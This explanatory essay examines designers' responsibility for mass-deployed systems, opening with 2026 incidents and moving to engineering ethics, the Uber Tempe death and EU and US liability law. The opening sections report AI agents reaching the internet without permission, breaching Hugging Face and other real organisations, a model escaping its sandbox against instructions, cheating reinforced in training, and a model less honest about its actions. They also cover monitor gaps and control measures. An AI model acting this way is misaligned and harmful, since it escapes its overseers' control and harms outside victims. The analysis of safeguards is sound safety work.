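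OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents doing the same during the cyber tests, but the on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its part in it.

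These agents had less supervision than OpenAI's products, although people usually picture a prototype as having someone watching each copy. OpenAI had left out several safeguards so that the tests would measure everything the models could do, and the automatic monitors that read agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT. At that rate, one test run could carry as much of this risk as a hundred runs of the same task in the product. Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for.

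### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of these runs hit the same organisation, so there were three victims.

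In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The earliest incident happened in April. When Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

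Anthropic attributes the incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to the models. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, had left a connection open. For much of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise in their written reasoning. This explanation is weakest for Claude Opus 4.7, which eventually noted in all four of its runs that its target was real but never stopped for that reason. A newer internal model did stop once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic thinks that more advanced models may respond better, but cautions that three incidents are not enough to establish this.

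### When a company's own staff use the model

Unreleased models can reach real systems during tests, but companies also use new models they have built for their own work. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before or without public release.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored what it did. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI once told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted them to a public site.

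OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep track of instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

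OpenAI argues that this supports starting with limited, monitored use, because its earlier tests had not revealed these failures. The argument has merit, but it depends on the monitoring. OpenAI published this argument on 20 July, the same day it linked the Hugging Face attack to agents it had not been monitoring.

The public posting also shows how hard it can be to undo a leak. It described a better method for a public competition in training small language models. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The method hurt nobody, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to take back.

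### Thousands of copies without a factory

An AI company can run a model at large scale before releasing it, because it can start another copy whenever it has a spare computer, while a car company has to build thousands of cars before it can run them. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, at least four times the number of Waymo's driverless cars, going by the 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November recalls. When OpenAI later looked for misbehaviour in past training and testing, it reviewed millions of runs.

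These figures measure different things. OpenAI launched its tens of thousands of agents in one group of tests, while Anthropic's 141,006 separate runs were spread over a longer period. An agent may also run for only hours or days. Still, each run adds exposure, as each mile does for a car.

Six of Anthropic's runs were harmful, or one in 23,500. At that rate, a company would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing a break-in over 50 runs and a 72% chance over 30,000. Counting the four related runs as a single event lowers the second figure to about 47%. The rate depends heavily on the model and the test, but a few dozen supervised runs could easily miss a failure that is likely at the scale of ordinary laboratory work.

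Communication between copies adds to the problem. Suppose that each of N agents has a small chance p of finding a way onto the internet. If they cannot communicate, the expected number with access is

Np

If the first to succeed can tell all the others, the expected number is

N × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

With 1,200 agents, each with a one in 10,000 chance of getting out, the first formula gives an expected 0.12 agents out and the second about 136. The chance that at least one agent gets out is 11% in both cases, but when the agents can communicate, all 1,200 get out if one does. Something like this happened in July, when agents posted what they had discovered and others used it. Isolating agents from one another can therefore matter as much as keeping them off the internet.

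### Is the greatest danger before release or after it?

One reading of these incidents is that the riskiest moment may come before a model's public release. At that point the model is new, its safety training may be unfinished, and testers may have removed some safeguards to measure its abilities. It also runs close to the company's own code and credentials. OpenAI accepts part of this in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), writing that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable.

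The way the July behaviour developed supports this view. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. A safety check just before release would have come months too late. If the hazard can arise during training, some safeguards have to be in place then too.

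The other, more reassuring reading is that the incidents did limited harm and the companies could stop the systems because few parties held them. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the work it knew of that used the main model's family and had locked away the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. It found and shut down one overlooked version on 29 July. If the public had been able to download those weights, no company could have recalled every copy. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and people could then use them for deliberate attacks.

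There is much better evidence that prototypes are easy to stop than that their problems are discovered early. The Hugging Face attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert, and METR does not know why so many ended then. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Both companies had all the records in one place, which helped them reconstruct events once they looked.

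The limited harm is not very strong evidence of safety either. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test score, and after they got into Hugging Face's servers, they had enough access to do much more damage than that goal required. A person directing them could have chosen a more harmful goal. So the incidents are a good reason for stronger safeguards during training and internal use, but they do not show that total risk is highest at that stage. Release may lower the risk per run, because products have more safeguards, while adding many more runs and some users who intend harm.

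### Pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It did so partly because of the attack and partly because early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. In August OpenAI said that many Astra jobs remained on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

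On 20 September a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026).

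| Pause in 2026 | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: staff use of its long-running model | Unwanted actions during internal use | Until it had added new safeguards |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The July attack and Astra's possible abilities | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
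| Anthropic: initial training of new advanced models | A decision unrelated to any safety incident | Six weeks |

In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described further incidents and a new process for OpenAI's staff to report safety problems. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is the state's claim and may include events far less serious than the attack.

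Internal testing can also work as intended. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and too ready to act without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems on both problems.

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop a job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that has to authorise a research job each time a model generates output. When ordered to stop a job, it cuts off further output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request.

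Stopping the tests faster would have made little difference in July, because most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. Staff had found the message board on 27 June and let the tests continue. Another of OpenAI's changes addresses that delay more directly by giving staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false when it is among the most severe. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Automatic monitors can also send a stop order to Control Room, and The Insider reports that a monitor caught the September incident.

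### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

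Such a case could rest on the claim that a model cannot do serious harm, that containment would hold if it tried, or that it would not try. The July attack makes each claim harder to defend for models of that kind. The agents broke into a well-defended company and escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, and nobody had instructed them to do either.

Aircraft makers can test a finished aircraft before it carries passengers, but an AI model changes throughout training and may become dangerous partway through. A safety argument written at the start of training has to rely mainly on containment, monitoring and what the developers know about earlier versions. It then needs revision as the model changes, which is presumably why OpenAI wants the documentation both before a training run begins and before it continues. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that new abilities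 may bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

By November OpenAI had put part of the proposal into practice. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external release. Once a model is deployed internally, staff can give it access to the wider internet, company messages and internal code, which weakens containment and makes OpenAI rely more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI also required an evaluation of Astra's behaviour before more staff could use it.

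A company that approves its own safety cases has a conflict of interest, since a refusal delays its own product. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months, partly to check whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use.

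OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's findings, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Competition makes all these measures harder to maintain. OpenAI says its pauses were costly and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards when it made them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose shared capability thresholds, according to InfoCom. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed a threshold. They suggest measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that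 laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses some improvements in reasoning. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the thresholds.

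## What designers owe when others make and use the copies

When a company tests its own cars or agents, the people who wrote the software can usually also stop it, explain what it did and pay for the damage. Mass deployment tends to split these roles. One company may write driving software, a second may build it into cars, and a third may run the cars as a taxi service. A pedestrian hit by one of the cars may never have heard of any of these companies.

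A common view is that designers' responsibility grows with the number of copies. It rests on three premises: every copy repeats the designers' choices, designers can foresee that people who know less than they do will use the copies, and designers are often the only ones able to repair a fault.

### How well the premises hold

*The Moral Responsibility of Engineers* holds that the intensity of engineers' responsibility is proportional to the number of beings whose lives, health or quality of life are at stake. This describes the care an engineer owes before release better than the blame they deserve afterwards. Suppose two engineers make the same careless mistake in different products, each expecting to sell 1,000 copies, and one product unexpectedly sells 50,000. The mistake in that product does far more harm, but the engineers were equally careless. An engineer who plans for 50,000 copies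 from the start, however, does owe more care.

How much more a designer owes as the fleet grows depends on the precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $2 million design review would prevent $100 of expected harm per vehicle. For 50 vehicles it would prevent $5,000 of harm, so the designer could reasonably skip it. For 50,000 it would prevent $5 million, and skipping it would be negligent. For either fleet, Hand's test would not require a backup sensor that costs $300 per vehicle and prevents $200 of harm. Building more copies therefore raises what a designer owes mainly for work the designer pays for once, such as analysis, testing and software.

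The designer can often foresee careless or uninformed use, and sometimes has direct evidence of it, as Google did from the cameras in its early prototypes. Boeing could have measured how ordinary crews reacted to a sensor failure on the 737 MAX. But some users know more than the designer about their own situation. A wartime drone pilot understands the local jamming better than the hobbyists who wrote the autopilot. Foresight can also be too general to help, as when Waymo expected construction work on freeways but not every arrangement of cones.

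By choosing how to distribute a system, the designer largely decides who can repair it later. Waymo owns its cars and could change the operating limits of every one in a day. Users of open-source software can repair it themselves if they have the skill. A company that lets the public download a model's weights cannot recall them. A designer that gives up control is therefore responsible for taking more care before release, because it can't rely on making repairs afterward.

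### Wiener and Samuel

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, worried about machines that act faster than their makers can judge. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but argued that they may do so only long after it has finished its task. He cited a checkers program that learned to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

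An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the owner also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared an owner who doesn't know to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their body. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time should be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want.

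Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal a few months later. In the part of his reply reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it does only what people have instructed it to do, and any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from rules the programmer specified. Two decades later, in draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for human failings.

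Samuel meant to defend the computer, but if everything a machine does comes from its programmers' rules, as he argued, then the programmers have to answer for what those rules do, including results they didn't expect. In Wiener's view, designers have to answer for starting something they could not stop in time. The two positions are easier to combine than either man suggested, because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still produce consequences that nobody works out soon enough, as Knight Capital's trading software did.

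Copying makes Wiener's problem harder. The designer has to understand how thousands of copies behave together as well as how one behaves alone, and information about the copies may arrive slowly or not at all.

### Deployment as an experiment on the public

If designers learn some of what they need to know only after release, the release is partly an experiment. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger developed this idea in *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983. Like experimenters, engineers start with incomplete knowledge and an uncertain outcome, and they have to watch the results to learn from them. Unlike medical researchers, they usually have no control group, and the people exposed often don't know they are taking part.

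The sociologists Krohn and Weyer point out in *Society as laboratory* (1994) that researchers develop theories of risk to prevent accidents but need accidents to test them. Today, for example, only more driving on public roads can establish Waymo's death rate.

Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Designers cannot ask every pedestrian, so Martin and Schinzinger accepted consent from a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure. The designers must also make the information a rational person would need widely available in understandable terms.

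The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that even this version is unworkable for new technology, for three reasons. Designers often cannot identify everyone at risk. Requiring individual consent would give each of those people a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information a rational person would need may not exist yet. He also doubts that a majority decision by the representative group would still count as informed consent.

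He proposes replacing it with sixteen conditions, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics and from the main codes for research on human subjects.

| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first; monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up consciously; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine society's resilience |
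| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people exposed; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give those exposed some influence; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Protect or exclude vulnerable people, or make sure they benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Conscious scaling is meant to prevent large-scale harm and to help people learn more from each step. It responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Society can change a technology easily while it is new, but doesn't yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel doesn't say how fast a designer may scale up a technology.

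His conditions on consent are harder to meet. A passenger can refuse a robotaxi, but a pedestrian can withdraw from the experiment only by staying off the streets. Approval by an elected body helps as long as the risk stays within that body's territory. Hugging Face's staff were exposed to OpenAI's cyber tests, though no one they had elected had approved the tests and OpenAI didn't expect the tests to reach them.

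Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have only limited experience of operating it, so a technology can be experimental with respect to some risks and not others. After fifty years, people had experience with some aspects of nuclear power, but not with storing its waste safely for up to 10,000 years. By this standard, Waymo's service is no longer very experimental with respect to injury crashes on city streets, but its freeway driving still is. The conditions can therefore stop applying to some of a company's risks while they still apply to others.

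The conditions are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and van de Poel doesn't want anyone to use them as a checklist. That flexibility is sensible for technologies as different as sunscreens and swarm robots. It also lets a company claim that its reasons are strong enough to override a condition, so the framework's value depends on who judges that claim.

### Blame when nobody expected the failure

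The operator is usually responsible for what a machine does if it behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something the manual ruled out, such as failing to brake. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that this arrangement doesn't work for learning machines, because they may do things that neither their makers nor their operators could have predicted, even in principle. He thought no one could be morally or legally responsible for such actions, so society would have to either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

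His claim is strongest for a single surprising action. A company with a large fleet can often predict the rate of harm even when it cannot predict individual cases. Waymo cannot know which of its cars will next be in an injury crash, but it can use its record to estimate roughly how often one will happen. By running the service, it chooses to accept that rate and can be held responsible for that choice. Mass deployment may therefore narrow the gap for common failures, because a company with a large fleet soon learns how often they happen. It does little to narrow the gap for a new fault that affects every copy at once, because the company has no record of that fault to learn from.

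The law can also make a company pay for harm that nobody is to blame for. In a 2017 report, an ethics commission set up by the German government placed responsibility for the safety of automated driving on manufacturers instead of a car's occupants. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reviews the report. Such a rule settles who compensates the victim, but not whether anyone did wrong. Matthias now places much of the problem with powerful companies. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that closing the gap means tackling firms such as Google and Apple.

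Many failures look unforeseeable only because no single person had all the facts. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. When a large organisation causes harm, so many people contribute that each one's responsibility seems to vanish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex computer systems make the problem worse, because it is harder to reconstruct what happened after something goes wrong. A company can do more about this problem than about true unpredictability, since it can decide beforehand who answers for which part, as Van de Poel's condition on dividing responsibilities requires.

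If nobody has made that division, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which the public focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

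Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) try to prevent such gaps through design, setting two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. Under "tracking", the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under "tracing", at least one person in the chain of design and use should understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Someone who can stop the system but doesn't know when to do so fails to meet the second condition.

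Under this account, people can remain in control of a machine that acts alone, which suits driverless fleets. But the tracing condition doesn't limit how many copies one informed person can answer for. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's remote staff understood the cars but could not keep up with the requests. For a large fleet, the condition would need to cover how many informed people are available during a surge in requests and how quickly they can act.

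### The death in Tempe

When Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, investigators could reconstruct the decisions that led to the crash. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. To avoid false alarms, they had also made the software wait a second before reacting to a danger, and they relied on the safety driver in emergencies.

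Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, the Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had also cut its test crews from two people to one in 2017, and it seldom checked the recordings from its in-car cameras.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone, though she denied watching it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing and where Herzberg crossed the road.

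Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The problem of many hands fits this case better than the responsibility gap Matthias described, because the car didn't learn behaviour that nobody could have predicted. People at Uber chose the one-second delay, the smaller crew and the disabled brakes, and anyone who had considered these choices together could have seen the danger. But different people could each have made a defensible choice while assuming that somebody else had covered the risk.

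Elish's idea explains part of the legal outcome, since the only person convicted was the one in the car. But Vasquez did bear some responsibility, because Uber paid her to watch the road and she could probably have prevented the death. It was unfair to treat her failure as the whole criminal case when Uber had relied on her supervision despite decades of research showing that people supervise reliable automation badly.

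Checking the system against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would have revealed its problems before the crash. The software failed the tracking condition because it didn't respond properly to a person crossing mid-block. Tracing was also a problem because the person expected to intervene had no control over the software's limits, and the people who had set those limits weren't present.

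Koopman and Widen note that the death came much earlier than expected from human drivers' fatality rate, which they put at about one death per 74 million miles in the US. Uber's cars had driven very roughly 3 million miles in self-driving mode, so at the human rate the chance of at least one death by then was about 4%. One death is weak evidence about a rate, but it gives some support to their concern that testing can raise the risk to other road users.

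### The duties that follow

The designer's clearest duty is to state the operating domain and, where the software allows it, to enforce the limits. Designers who know where a system fails should not leave each buyer to discover it. They can tell a prototype's only driver in person. Once the system is sold to thousands of strangers, many may not read the manual, but the software can prevent the system from starting on a road it cannot handle.

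Warnings and training should cover how the system fails as well as how to use it. The designer of a mass-market product cannot train everyone, so it must either make the product safe for untrained users or sell only to organisations that will train them. Warnings and training do not protect bystanders. No warning in Uber's driver handbook could have helped Herzberg, so a designer that relies on warnings still owes more to people outside the car.

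Designers have to look for failures after release, which is the practical answer to Wiener's ataxia. This duty is strongest when only the designer can see the pattern. An owner whose car brakes for no reason may think it a fluke, but a manufacturer with a hundred such reports has evidence of a defect. Van de Poel's condition on privacy applies to these records, because they can also reveal where people go and what they do.

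A designer that knows about a defect has a duty to repair it or, if no repair works, to withdraw the system from the conditions in which it fails. Waymo did both in 2026, though it took its cars off the freeways only after repeated incidents. A small designer may be unable to keep repairing its product for the life of that product, and may go out of business first. It could arrange for another firm to take over the code and the update servers, or design the copies to shut down safely when support ends. A designer that can do none of these things has a reason to sell fewer copies.

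Refusing some buyers is the most disputed duty. *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947) is a reply to a researcher at an aircraft company who had asked for a copy of Wiener's wartime work for a guided missile project. Wiener refused because he expected such missiles to kill civilians indiscriminately. He admitted that his protest was only "pro forma", since the company could get the paper from the government with enough effort. Similarly, DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine, but both armies still obtained its drones.

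A refusal that doesn't stop the buyer may still delay the work, raise its cost or make the refuser's position public, as Wiener hoped his letter would. Refusal has the most effect when the buyer has no substitute and needs continuing service. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can close a customer's account, and the customer keeps no copy. The company can also investigate one customer who wants 10,000 copies much more thoroughly than 10,000 customers who want one each.

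### Where the designer's responsibility ends

Critics reply that designers cannot answer for everything other people do with their work. Holding ArduPilot's developers responsible for the attack on Russian air bases would ignore the decision of the people who planned it. It could also discourage useful work, and operators might take less care if they expected the designer to be blamed.

The objection is right that a designer's responsibility has limits. A designer's share of responsibility should shrink when a later user understands the system, deliberately chooses a new purpose and can prevent the harm, and it should shrink further if that user changes the software. But few customers of mass-market systems fit this description. A driver whose attention drifts after a driver-assistance system has worked flawlessly for a month has not chosen a new purpose, and the manufacturer can find out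 in advance how many drivers will become inattentive.

One party can also be responsible for a harm without making another less responsible. The driver in Tempe had a duty to the public to stay attentive, but Uber also had a duty not to rely entirely on her attention to keep the public safe, and both could fail in the same crash.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 rules on liability for defective products. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the old rules. An injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

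The new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so volunteers who share an autopilot without charge are not liable under it, but a company that sells a drone containing the same code can be liable.

| Designer's duty | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| State the operating domain | Courts consider the instructions, but also any reasonably foreseeable use |
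| Warn | A warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe |
| Train users | No separate duty, though courts consider the needs of the intended users |
| Monitor | No separate duty, but the manufacturer may lose a defence once a fault becomes discoverable |
| Repair | The manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply safety updates within its control |
| Withdraw | Courts take any recall into account when they decide whether a product was defective |
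| Refuse some buyers | Not covered, because liability requires a defect |

Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The directive's preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration, which closely matches the Tempe problem. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party's mistake contributes to the damage. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them. The companies then have to sort out their shares among themselves, which is a practical answer to the problem of many hands. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on the manufacturer's liability for the change.

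The directive's largest change concerns updates. Manufacturers could previously escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They no longer can if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within their control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. The directive doesn't itself require updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable for harm caused by an owner's failure to install an update it supplied.

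A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Showing that its own engineers missed the defect is not enough. The relevant period now runs until the product leaves the manufacturer's control, which could be years after sale for a fleet that receives updates.

Scale may therefore weaken this defence, because faults come to light sooner in a large fleet. Once a fault is known, a manufacturer that can still update the vehicles would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered it. Courts have yet to apply the new rules, so it is uncertain how they will treat rare failures in machine-learning systems. Member states may also remove the defence, in some cases only for particular kinds of product.

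The directive also leaves out much of the harm that large fleets can cause. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A firm that lost money in bad trades, an airline whose computers crashed or a city whose streets filled with stalled taxis would have to claim under a contract or another area of law instead.

### Proposals and practice in the United States

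American product liability law is mostly state law. Courts commonly recognise a manufacturer's duty to warn buyers about dangers it discovers after sale, but they are more reluctant to require a recall unless a regulator has ordered one or the company has already started one. The duties to repair and withdraw are therefore weaker in private lawsuits than the moral argument suggests, and depend more on regulators such as NHTSA.

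Juries can divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer, which the Tempe prosecution did not do. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot was in a fatal crash in Florida after its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

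Koopman and Widen would hold automated vehicles to the legal standard for people. They call the software a "computer driver" and ask whether it was as careful as an ordinarily prudent person would have been. If a careful human would have stopped, a victim would not need to find the faulty line of code. A good overall record would not excuse the failure. In one of their hypothetical cases, automated vehicles cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. Most people would think those victims still had a valid complaint.

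Congress has considered a rule that sounds similar. Under the BUILD America 250 Act, which the leaders of the House transport committee released on 17 May 2026, the manufacturer of a truck that needs no human driver would take on a driver's usual duties for the task of driving. FreightWaves explains that the bill would not settle who pays after a crash. It would neither create nor expand strict liability, and it would preserve existing defences, such as the argument that the victim was partly at fault.

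The bill would still make several of the designer's duties enforceable. Manufacturers would have to define each truck's operating domain and submit a safety case, an argument that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Truck operators would have to report serious crashes, and remote staff who perform the driving task would need commercial licences. None of this would apply until the Department of Transportation had written a detailed standard, for which the bill allows two years.

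## How much more caution a larger scale calls for

Anyone who writes or judges a safety case has to decide how safe is safe enough, and the answer may depend on how many copies will run. The simplest rule starts from a fixed amount of harm that people will tolerate in a year. Rearranging the formula for expected harm then gives

permitted failure rate = tolerable harm/(copies × use per copy × harm per failure)

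To keep total harm from rising when a system has a thousand times as many copies, each copy must fail only a thousandth as often. This rule suits harm that nobody would suffer without the system. If a company flies 50 delivery drones over a city and wants to fly 50,000, residents can reasonably demand that falling drones injure no more of them than before. Their case is weaker if the extra drones go to a thousand other cities. Each resident's risk then stays the same and each new city gets deliveries in return, so a fixed national limit on injuries would be hard to justify.

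The rule can increase total harm when the system replaces something more dangerous. If a regulator capped deaths from driverless cars at ten a year, and the cars had half the death rate of US drivers in 2013, the fleet would have to stop growing at about 1.8 billion miles a year, even though each further billion miles would prevent five or six deaths if it replaced human driving.

### The cost of waiting

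*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) says that perhaps the strongest argument against research on how automated vehicles should behave is that anything that slows automation indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime.

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple way to estimate those deaths. The user chooses how fast driverless cars spread, how safe they are at first and how safe they become, whether owners can upgrade them, and how much they add to traffic. The user also chooses how driving and the safety of ordinary cars would change without them. The model calculates annual deaths with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves stress that it doesn't predict any of the inputs.

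They ran the model on 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better than human drivers by 2035 | Little left to make |
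| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The accompanying study, *The Enemy of Good*, compared admitting cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to the main results quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), admitting them at 10% saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all the conditions tested. Over about 30 years it saved more in all of them, often by more than half a million.

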